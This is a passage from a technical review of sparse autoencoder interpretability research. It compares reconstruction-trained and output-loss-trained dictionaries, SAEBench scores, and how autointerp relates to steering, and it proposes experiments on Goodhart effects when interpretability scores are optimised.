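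When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the output-trained SAEs explained much more of the variance, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Shrinkage therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the reconstruction error.

A second problem was that two KL-only SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different directions. Two local SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar directions, as did two downstream SAEs. The cause may be that KL divergence, like completeness, has no unique best solution. If a later layer used only the sum of two coordinates, the reconstructions $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$ would be equally good, and so would any dictionary that produced either. A researcher who finds concepts in one KL-only SAE therefore has little reason to think they belong to the language model, since a second run would have produced different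 ones.

Researchers often take tightly clustered directions as a sign that an SAE has split one concept into many. For each latent, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest other direction in the dictionary. Compared with the local SAE, the average similarity was 0.166 lower for the KL-only SAE and 0.04 lower for the downstream SAE. By this measure, the KL-only SAE is the best of the three because it has the least splitting, but it was also the one that could not be reproduced across random seeds.

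### What the autointerp scores could detect

Braun and colleagues ran an autointerp test to check whether improving the training losses had made the latents harder to interpret. The test covered about 200 random latents per SAE. For each latent, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a description from five strongly activating passages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made predictions for twenty passages.

At similar L0, the downstream and local SAEs were indistinguishable, with average score differences of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.03 at layers 2, 6 and 10. The samples were small, and the 95% intervals at layers 2 and 6 extend to a loss of about 0.07, so the comparison could have missed a modest decline. At similar output loss, the downstream SAE scored higher by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02, and the first two differences were statistically significant. But in those pairs the downstream SAE had about half as many active latents. Since its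 advantage disappeared at similar L0, the higher scores probably reflect sparser firing more than a better choice of concepts.

These comparisons leave out the KL-only SAE because the paper reports no autointerp scores for it. According to the abstract, end-to-end training does not make SAEs less interpretable, but the evidence covers only the downstream version. A good score for the KL-only SAE would have settled little, because autointerp depends on where a latent fires, not on the direction it adds or what later layers do with it. The latents in two dictionaries can be entirely different and still all be easy to describe.

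### The Goodhart defence of output loss

Braun and colleagues raise the Goodhart's law objection themselves. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise measures of that directly. In terms of the model $M = G + \xi$, they claim that output loss is part of the true quality $G$, not merely correlated with it.

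Braun and colleagues found good evidence for this view at layer 10. A plot that groups latents by similarity showed a region with 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE. The latents had no common subject, but their directions all pointed away from the leading principal component of the activations. To test whether the language model uses that component, the researchers replaced its value with the value from an unrelated text at every position except the first. The predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, which was lower than for any other of the first thirty principal components. The local SAE reproduced this component faithfully because it accounts for a lot of variance, and apparently used hundreds of latents to do so. The downstream SAE reproduced it poorly (a correlation of 0.26 between input and output, away from the first position), which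 increases its reconstruction error but has almost no effect on the language model's predictions.

Latents for common words showed a milder version of the same contrast. At layer 6, the downstream SAE had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. The local SAE had separate latents for the "by" in "led by", "stop by", "directed by" and several other phrases. The model might need some of these distinctions, but the downstream SAE kept the model's predictions about as accurate without them.

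The KL-only SAE is much harder to reconcile with the defence. Braun and colleagues name three measures of performance explained: the rise in cross-entropy, KL divergence, and reconstruction error at later layers. The KL-only SAE improved the first two, which measure whether the predictions match, but did far worse on the third, which measures whether the network reaches those predictions through the same intermediate states. "Performance explained" therefore covers at least two properties, and training on one made the other worse.

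Whether that matters depends on the use. The defence may satisfy somebody who wants a compact substitute for a layer and cares only that the whole model behaves as before, but not somebody who wants to know how the model arrives at an answer, because the SAE has changed that computation. Output loss may well be part of $G$ for both of them. But improving one part of $G$ raises the total only if the other parts don't fall by more, and the KL loss has no term to keep them from falling.

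### Holding the path in place

The downstream term in the third loss fixed this by penalising the SAE when activations at later layers differ from their original values. The SAE can still drop unused information at its own layer. In the later layers, the downstream SAE's reconstruction error was extremely close to the local SAE's. Its directions agreed across seeds, and most were much closer to the local SAE's directions than the KL-only SAE's were, but one group resembled nothing in the local dictionary.

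Braun and colleagues describe the downstream SAE as matching the KL-only one in its trade-off between L0 and output loss, but the individual runs at layer 6 suggest it does slightly worse. A KL-only SAE with an L0 of 39.7 raised cross-entropy by 0.099, and the downstream SAE with an L0 of 36.8 raised it by 0.124. The extra reconstruction terms add almost nothing to the training time of the KL-only version, but both SAEs take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a local one. The weight $\beta$ on these terms was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10, and Braun and colleagues found the weights hard to tune. They also acknowledge that the terms may bring back some of the functionally unimportant latents that output training was meant to remove.

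Training on reconstruction at later layers also makes it less useful for evaluation. This measure revealed the KL-only SAE's changed path because no SAE had trained on it. The downstream SAE's loss includes the measure, so a good value is no longer independent evidence that the path is right. The agreement between seeds is more convincing, since no term in the loss rewards it.

A later experiment gives a reason for caution about this kind of repair. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) approximates the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of a sublayer instead of reconstructing an activation. To test internal faithfulness, it replaces the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer with the transcoder version, keeps the other layers from the original model, and measures how much the predictions change.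 If the transcoder version works through the same internal states as the original, the original layers should work with it wherever the two are joined.

With the full training loss, every hybrid stayed closer to the original predictions than the complete imitation did, so the internal errors were no worse than the final output indicated. When the researchers removed a term they call the bridging loss, the error in the internal activations stayed low but the hybrids' KL divergence rose substantially. Activations can therefore be close to the originals in squared error and still be unsuitable as input to the original layers. The downstream term of Braun and colleagues is also a squared error, so it could be low despite the same kind of mismatch.

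### A short fine-tune at the end

The figure of 2 to 3.5 times longer training understates the extra computation in most settings. Researchers who train on reconstruction error can run the language model once, stop at the layer they need, and store the activations. They can then shuffle the stored activations, which improves training, and reuse them for many SAEs. Training on the model's output requires running the whole model forwards and backwards for every SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, this can take up to 48 times as much computation to run the language model.

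His alternative is to train on reconstruction error as usual and add output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The difficulty is that KL divergence and MSE have very different sizes. Karvonen saw ratios between 50 and 1,000, depending on the model and the layer. He recomputes the balance for each batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

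If the MSE is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.02, then $\alpha$ is 100 and each term contributes half of a total of 2. The total always equals the old MSE, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first phase keeps roughly the same force in the second. The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, since otherwise the second term would just be another copy of the MSE. With $\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is

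$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}} + \frac{\nabla\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

and a 1% improvement in KL divergence counts for as much as a 1% improvement in MSE.

Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone reached virtually the same validation loss as fine-tuning that kept the MSE term, but its MSE was significantly worse. This fits what Braun and colleagues found, because many reconstructions can produce nearly the same output, and the MSE term keeps the reconstruction near the original activation.

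Fine-tuning reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20% to 50%. Karvonen also trained SAEs from the start on both KL divergence and reconstruction error (MSE) at the SAE's own layer, a combination that none of Braun and colleagues' three losses uses. These SAEs trained for 500 million tokens and were compared with SAEs that had 475 million tokens of ordinary training followed by 25 million of fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning matched or beat training on both terms from the start with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half the time. It did worse with 20, where it had not finished converging. With 160 active latents, training on MSE alone did about as well as training on both terms from the start.

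### Lower output loss from the same concepts

Karvonen suggests that such a short phase can recover the whole benefit of end-to-end training because SAEs trained on reconstruction error share a common source of error that is easy to correct. If these SAEs had learned thousands of wrong concepts, replacing them should have taken a long time. Several of his experiments support his explanation.

In one experiment, he restricted the fine-tuning to a rank-2 adapter, a change to a weight matrix that is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows. When the adapter is applied to the decoder, its changes to the latents' directions all lie in the same plane. The SAE had about 65,000 latents, too many for the adapter to rework individually, but it still achieved more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

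In another experiment, he left the SAE unchanged and added a small linear correction after it, so that the model received $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$ instead of $\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. Since $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$, this is the same as replacing the decoder with $(I + UV)W_D$ and adjusting its bias to match. Every latent fires exactly as before, but all the decoder directions undergo the same linear transformation. These corrections achieved roughly 60% of the gain. Adding one to an already fine-tuned SAE barely improved it further, which suggests that both methods were correcting the same error.

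Suppose, for example, that an SAE reproduces activations well except along one direction $u$, where it always returns 80% of the right amount. If the activations vary little along $u$, the effect on MSE is small, but the output loss will be large if later layers depend heavily on $u$. Multiplying the reconstruction's component along $u$ by 1.25 corrects the error on every token, which lowers the output loss without discovering a new concept.

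Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) provide an even cleaner demonstration in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, because they froze the dictionary and changed the language model. They inserted a finished SAE into a model and trained low-rank adapters on the model's weights to bring its predictions with the SAE in place closer to its original ones. With the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, so each latent fired on the same tokens, at the same strength, and added the same direction. The SAE's MSE, L0 and autointerp score therefore could not change, but the rise in cross-entropy it causes shrank by 30% to 55% after only 15 million tokens of training.

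Output loss therefore depends on both the dictionary and the layers that follow it. An improvement of this size can occur without any change in the dictionary, so it isn't by itself evidence that a method found better concepts. In one experiment, adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may be fairly simple.

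Some of the improvement may still come from real changes in the dictionary. In Karvonen's comparison, adapting only the layers after the SAE improved output loss much less than fine-tuning the SAE itself, and the linear corrections left about 40% of the gain unexplained. These experiments also don't cover the KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues, which were trained on output loss from the beginning and ended with very different directions.

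An easy correction can also be useful. When researchers trace which latents cause a prediction, they usually have to include an "error node" for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors. Errors compound when several SAEs are used at once. Chen and colleagues inserted seven into Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the model's cross-entropy to 7.83. Their adapters brought it down to 2.78, but a researcher who uses them is studying an altered model.

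They also checked whether their adapters had the same fault as the KL-only SAE. On 500,000 tokens, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been before the adaptation. So training on output loss doesn't have to send the model down a different path. Here the SAE had been trained on reconstruction error and stayed fixed, so the adaptation started near the original path and could move away from it only in limited ways. The gains were uneven, and cross-entropy got worse on 37% of tokens.

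Chen and colleagues also trained end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which extends the first finding of Braun and colleagues to larger models. On Gemma, the end-to-end SAE reached a cross-entropy of 2.60 in 37 hours, compared with 59 hours for an ordinary TopK SAE. After 243 hours it reached 2.57, which the ordinary SAE never did. The adapters reached that loss in 12 hours. On Llama, the end-to-end SAE had the lowest final loss of all the methods. But Chen and colleagues compared their end-to-end SAEs with the other methods only on loss and training time, so these runs do not retest the findings on seeds or internal paths.

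### SAEBench scores after output training

Karvonen did look at other scores. He ran the SAEBench suite on SAEs from its collection before and after fine-tuning them for 15 million tokens, and on the SAEs trained end-to-end from the start. The table shows the direction of each change, with a dash where he describes no clear change.

| SAEBench test | ReLU SAEs, after fine-tuning | TopK SAEs, after fine-tuning | Full end-to-end, against MSE training |
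|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Better | – | – |
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |
| SCR | Worse | Better | Worse |
| TPP | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Unlearning | – | Worse | – |
| Absorption | – | – | Worse |

Fine-tuning clearly improved output loss for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but no held-out test improved for both. The ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL. Karvonen points out that ReLU SAEs may have more to gain because their reconstructions are worse to begin with and their penalty causes shrinkage. The declines in SCR and TPP deserve less weight because Chanin advises against using either score. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. With SCR and TPP excluded, their only remaining changes were declines in RAVEL and unlearning.

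Chen and colleagues' results make even the improvements hard to interpret. They ran most of the SAEBench tests on one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B before and after adapting the language model around it, this time with adapters on every layer.

| Score | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| SCR (best setting) | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| TPP (best setting) | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
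| Autointerp | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The SAE's weights were identical in both columns. SCR and TPP rose, as they did when Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs, and single-latent probing also rose. The adapters had changed the activations entering the SAE, so its latents fired somewhat differently, but every latent kept its direction. If these gains had followed a change in the SAE's design, they could easily have been taken as evidence of a better dictionary. Autointerp and absorption, which bear more directly on whether latents are readable and complete, hardly changed. These figures come from a single SAE, without error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise.

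A steering test by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They amplified a latent's direction in the activations and measured how much this raised the likelihood the model assigned to texts on that latent's subject. On a scale where the original likelihoods run from 0 to 100, the increase was 2.50 points larger in the adapted model for a "Donald Trump" latent and 0.44 points larger for a Covid-19 latent, with no clear increase on unrelated texts. Adapting the model made the same latents slightly more effective for steering it.

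The last column of Karvonen's table has the most worrying results for output training. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned SAEs but notably lower scores on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. The lower RAVEL and absorption scores would be a concern even without SCR and TPP. Comparing the two kinds of SAE on cross-entropy alone would not have revealed these differences.

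Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data is partly responsible. Output training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains many related tokens, whereas ordinary training shuffles the tokens. But in this comparison, the SAE trained on MSE alone received the same data in the same unshuffled order, so the explanation works only if the lack of shuffling harms KL training more than MSE training. Karvonen also raised the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning, which should reduce the problem, but the SAEBench scores changed very little.

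Karvonen also suggests a more favourable explanation, that end-to-end SAEs may represent what the model really computes and score lower because that computation is more entangled than the tests allow for. This is possible, since SAEBench favours neat, separable concepts chosen by people. The RAVEL results are harder to explain this way, because RAVEL tests the model's own answers, although people chose the facts to edit. Comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds would be a useful further test, because dictionaries that track the model's real computation should resemble each other. The KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues failed that test. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs might do better because an MSE term constrained them, but he doesn't report a comparison across seeds.

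### Output loss in Gemma Scope 2

The fine-tuning method has since reached a large public release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on reconstruction error and then fine-tuned "a select few" on output loss, citing both Braun and Karvonen. Their formula adds a weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the downstream loss) to Karvonen's:

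$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. As before, $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal in size, so $\beta$ is the relative weight of the output loss at any layer or width.

The SAE evaluation covers four scores: the rise in cross-entropy, the share of variance left unexplained, how often latents fire, and autointerp. The loss for SAEs with output fine-tuning includes the first two. McDougall and colleagues also trained every SAE in the collection with a penalty on latents that fire too often, so the third score is a training target too. They report that an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent firing on more than 10% of tokens. Autointerp is therefore the only held-out metric for the fine-tuned SAEs.

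Autointerp may be a weak check on this fine-tuning because its scores depend only on where latents fire. The encoder determines that, and in three of the four configurations Karvonen examined, fine-tuning altered the decoder more than the encoder. McDougall and colleagues report that higher L0 and greater width improve fidelity with little effect on interpretability, but they give no separate results for the SAEs fine-tuned on output loss. They ran none of the SAEBench tests, so they did not check whether the JumpReLU SAEs in this release show the declines in RAVEL and unlearning that Karvonen saw for TopK SAEs. They caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

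People who use the collection may not know which SAEs were fine-tuned on output loss. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs by layer, width and L0 and doesn't mention this fine-tuning. It does mention a version of the Matryoshka loss, adopted because it has been found to reduce absorption. The technical report doesn't measure absorption either. The model card for one of the chat models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, sorts its folders by part of the network and type of dictionary, and no folder name identifies an SAE fine-tuned on output loss. A researcher who compares SAEs from the collection by their effect on cross-entropy could therefore be comparing some that were trained on that score with others that weren't.

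## Comparisons of many trained dictionaries

Few researchers have repeated the output-loss experiments with other scores as the training target. An easier way to get evidence is to train many SAEs that differ in architecture, width and sparsity, compute every score for each one, and check whether the SAE that does best on one score also does best on the others.

Comparing many trained SAEs on several scores can show what a developer would lose by choosing on one of them, even if nobody optimised for that score. A developer who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would lose nothing if it also had the least absorption, but if the rankings disagreed, the developer would give up whatever the other candidates did better.

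### Seven architectures and eight scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for SAEBench, using seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-annealing SAEs use a penalty that moves closer to a plain count of active latents during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. Each was trained on activations from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M, and all saw 500 million tokens in the same order.

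Most earlier architectures had been compared on the trade-off between fidelity and L0. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, and only p-annealing and ReLU were clearly worse than the rest.

Matryoshka came fifth in that ranking, but when L0 was between 40 and 200 it did best on five of the eight SAEBench scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. A developer who chose BatchTopK for its slightly better reconstruction would have given up this advantage.

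The five wins don't deserve equal weight. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and the sparse probing scores all fell within a narrow range. Of the other two, absorption and RAVEL, RAVEL is probably the more independent, because the nested design targets much the same problem that the absorption score measures.

Other pairs of architectures also ranked differently depending on the metric. P-annealing scored better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU SAEs were the worst on loss recovered, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of all.

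The Matryoshka result may not hold for every language model, since its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model is too small to represent professions and demographics strongly enough for the test to work, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is plausible, but the ranking of architectures still rests mostly on one layer of one model.

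They also scored TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training, which is a mild test of optimisation pressure. If further lowering the training loss damaged the other scores, some of them should have peaked and then fallen. Instead, many gained most of their value in the first 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. So the disagreement between scores came mainly from the choice of architecture and settings, not from training for too long.

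### Width and sparsity

The table shows how the scores changed with the two settings that developers adjust most. A dash means that Karvonen and colleagues describe no clear trend.

| Score | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 (less sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Autointerp | Better | Worse |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| RAVEL | – | Better |
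| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most, better for Matryoshka | Often best at moderate L0 |

The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, followed the same pattern. The wider ones scored better on loss recovered and autointerp but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. This fits the theory of absorption, but undertraining might also contribute, because the wider SAEs in the main panel trained on no more text than the narrow ones.

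Adding latents therefore improves loss recovered, which measures fidelity, and autointerp, which measures readability, but it makes absorption worse. A developer who watches only the first two scores could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the dictionary has improved, because the two measure quite different things.

Autointerp scores are also higher at low L0, where Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption. Choosing dictionaries by autointerp score therefore pushes both settings toward more absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and argue against combining the scores into one number because any weights would be arbitrary.

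The conflict between L0 and autointerp can change with the training loss, however. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) changes the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE. The new loss is the average error from reconstructing each activation with its strongest latent, its two strongest, and so on up to 128. A latent then has to be useful even when few others are used with it.

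Ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower on autointerp when trained with 128 active latents than with 32. The new SAE scored almost the same at both levels, and its reconstruction was as good as or better than that of SAEs trained separately for each level. The loss did not include autointerp, so this is an improvement on a held-out metric. But the experiment covered only Gemma-2-2B and did not test absorption or steering, so the new SAE could be worse in other ways.

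### Does a readable dictionary steer better?

Some developers also use latents for steering, as in the test by Chen and colleagues. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher autointerp scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, using five architectures and six levels of L0 (from about 50 to 820) on each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B.

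For each SAE, the researchers averaged the autointerp score over 100 random latents and then steered with the same latents. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. They chose the steering strength on five instructions and computed the score on five others.

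They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is based on the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order. It is 1 if the scores agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. Without ties, the share of pairs in agreement is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

Across all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs (95% interval 58% to 71%). About two thirds of these pairs compare SAEs on different language models, a choice developers rarely face. Within a single model, $\tau$ was 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.22 (not statistically significant) for Gemma-2-2B.

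Some of this agreement may come from sparsity. If sparser SAEs are both easier to describe and better for steering, the two scores will agree even if readability has nothing to do with steering. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs with similar L0:

| L0, approximately | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

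The average is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Each group has only 15 SAEs, and only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Autointerp may predict steering fairly well among very sparse SAEs and poorly among denser ones, but a larger sample is needed to confirm this.

Both scores also depend on the description that the autointerp procedure wrote for the latent, because the steered text has to contain the concept it describes. One description for a Gemma-2-2B latent is "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts". Such a description makes it hard for a judge to predict where the latent fires and for a model to write text that clearly expresses the concept, so it lowers both scores. The correlation between autointerp and steering may therefore be weaker than 0.298 for a developer who starts with her own concept.

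### Choosing the latents as well

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many latents have little effect on the model's output. To find the effective ones, they amplified one latent at a time after the neutral opening "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token rose or fell. They then steered with only the latents that caused the largest changes.

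| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without selecting latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| After selecting latents | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The scores more than doubled, but part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried subsets of different sizes for each SAE and kept the one with the highest steering score. They don't describe testing the chosen subsets on new instructions.

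After this step, $\tau$ was −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes for the most effective latents. But the new $\tau$ compares autointerp with each SAE's percentage gain from selecting latents, not with its final steering score.

Using percentage gains instead of final scores makes a large difference. Suppose selection raises SAE A's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and SAE B's from 0.20 to 0.40. B is better for steering both before and after selection, but it gains only 100% while A gains 200%. If B also has the higher autointerp score, the calculation counts the pair as a disagreement even though the SAE with the higher autointerp score is the better one. SAEs with high autointerp scores tended to start with better steering scores, which makes a large percentage gain harder. A value near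 zero is therefore compatible with autointerp still predicting the final scores.

The interpretability score in this calculation was still the average over 100 random latents, so it doesn't show whether the chosen latents were harder to interpret. The result supports the narrower claim that autointerp scores don't predict how much an SAE benefits from a good choice of latents.

A test on single latents gives better evidence that readable firing and effective steering need not occur together. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best latent for it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. The agents could write texts and see which latents fired on them but could not try steering, so they searched by firing patterns, and steering served as a held-out metric.

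The agent built on Kimi K3 scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing latents that fire on the concept and not on similar texts, close to the 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. Its steering score was 30.3, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because some of the expert latents were public steering presets, presumably picked because they steer well. The agents' results still show that a latent can fire in nearly all the right places but have a weak effect on what the model writes.

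### What choosing on autointerp gains and costs

A developer who picked the SAE with the highest autointerp score out of 30 could expect a steering score about 1.0 standard deviation above average, half the gain from choosing on steering directly. This rough estimate assumes that the two scores are jointly normal, in which case Kendall's $\tau$ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$. The average $\tau$ within a single model was 0.327, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The best of 30 SAEs on any normally distributed score is expected to lie about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying this by 0.49 gives the estimate of 1.0.

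So she would have had more readable latents and somewhat better steering than with a random pick. She would have missed about half of the available improvement in steering between SAEs, as well as the gains from choosing latents by their effect on the output. If she had been free to vary width and sparsity too, the SAEBench trends suggest she would have ended up with a wide, very sparse dictionary with more absorption. This prediction is less certain for sparsity than for width, because Wang and colleagues describe the opposite sparsity trend in their own SAEs, with absorption growing as L0 rises.

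### Why a correlation may not survive optimisation

All these figures describe SAEs that researchers trained for reconstruction and sparsity. A search that rewarded autointerp could find very different SAEs, because it would reward changes that ordinary training does not. For example, a latent that fires only on the word "from" is easy to describe, so a dictionary of single-word latents could score very well while containing no abstract concepts. SAEBench also averages autointerp over a sample of latents that are not dead, so the average would rise if the latents that are hardest to describe stopped firing altogether.

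The correlation could also understate the link between autointerp and steering. Karvonen and colleagues note that autointerp often fails to separate architectures. When the SAEs in a panel have similar scores, measurement noise accounts for much of their ranking, which weakens any correlation with steering. A search that produced much larger differences in autointerp might reveal a stronger link.

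The panels also can't separate the causes of a difference very well. The 90 SAEs of Wang and colleagues include only one for each combination of model, architecture and L0. If a JumpReLU SAE beats a Gated one at an L0 of 80, the reason could be the architecture or a lucky random seed, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Architectures trained with a penalty also reach their target L0 only approximately, so differences between architectures partly reflect differences in sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing new methods at several levels of L0, which averages out some of the variation between seeds. Measuring that variation would require several seeds for each combination.

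### The missing experiment

No known study has used a language model's autointerp score as a training loss, a reward or the objective of an architecture search. The score is hard to use as a loss partly because it depends on a written description, which gradients can't easily pass through.

The nearest case comes from vision, where one interpretability score can be computed without a written description. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced this score to measure monosemanticity, or whether a latent stands for a single concept. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector. The score is high if the images that strongly activate a latent have similar vectors, with each image weighted by how strongly it activates the latent.

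Comparing every pair among a million images would be far too slow for training. *MonoLoss* (2026) replaces the comparison with an equivalent calculation that needs only one pass through the images. For vectors $e_n$ of length one and activation strengths $a_n$, the following identity makes such a shortcut possible:

$$\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\,(e_n \cdot e_m) = \Big\|\sum_n a_n e_n\Big\|^2 - \sum_n a_n^2$$

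Computing the right-hand side takes only two running totals. Adding the faster score as a training term improved monosemanticity for every combination of image encoder and SAE tested, which is unsurprising because monosemanticity was the target. Class purity, which concerns whether a latent's images share a labeled class, also improved in every combination and is better evidence.

But both measures concern the images on which a latent fires, and neither penalises it for missing images it should have fired on. A "dog" latent that stopped firing on poodles might even score higher, because its remaining images would be more alike. Training on monosemanticity could therefore encourage absorption. The target also depends on similarity as measured by one encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that uses neither such an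 encoder nor concept labels, so it would be a useful held-out check.

For language models, the simplest version of the missing experiment is a search over finished SAEs. A researcher would train 100 SAEs with varied architectures, widths, sparsities and seeds, then pick the one with the highest autointerp score from random groups of 3, 10 and 30, and from all 100. For each group size, the researcher would record the winner's absorption, RAVEL, output loss and steering scores. If those scores kept improving as the groups grew, but by less each time, the Goodhart effect would be benign. If they improved and then worsened, autointerp would be unsafe to search on beyond a certain point. Repeating the search with reconstruction error, the usual target, would show whether autointerp is any worse.

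The winning dictionary would also need a new autointerp score, from different latents, different passages and a different judge, to separate readability from luck. *CE-Bench* (2025) would be a poor check because its developers treat SAEBench as ground truth and searched for the sparsity penalty weight that best aligned their score with existing results. A better check is a test that Gao and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small, which replaces the latents' real activations with ones predicted from their explanations and measures the output loss. A dictionary does well on this test only if its latents are explainable and account for much of what the model does.

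This search would take little compute. Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in about 17 hours on two GPUs, so training 100 would take around 57 hours. Karvonen and colleagues report that autointerp takes about nine minutes per SAE, so scoring all 100 would take about 15 hours. Steering takes about 15 hours per SAE, so the researcher might test it only on the top-scoring SAEs. A smaller version of the search could use the published SAEBench panel, with no new training.

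Searching over finished SAEs optimizes the score only moderately. To optimize it harder, researchers could train a small network to predict a latent's autointerp score from its activations and add that prediction to the SAE's loss. The predicted score should measure improvement over an uninformed guess, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes. In SAEBench, for example, a description that lets the judge classify twelve of the fourteen passages correctly scores 86%, only 14 percentage points above the baseline of rejecting every passage.

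## Null tests: high scores without learned concepts

Until somebody runs such a search, null tests offer indirect evidence about what it would favour. In a null test, researchers compute the usual scores for a dictionary that shouldn't contain learned concepts, either because the language model learned nothing or because part of the dictionary is random. If that dictionary scores well, something other than learned concepts can produce a high score, so optimising the score may not lead to learned concepts.

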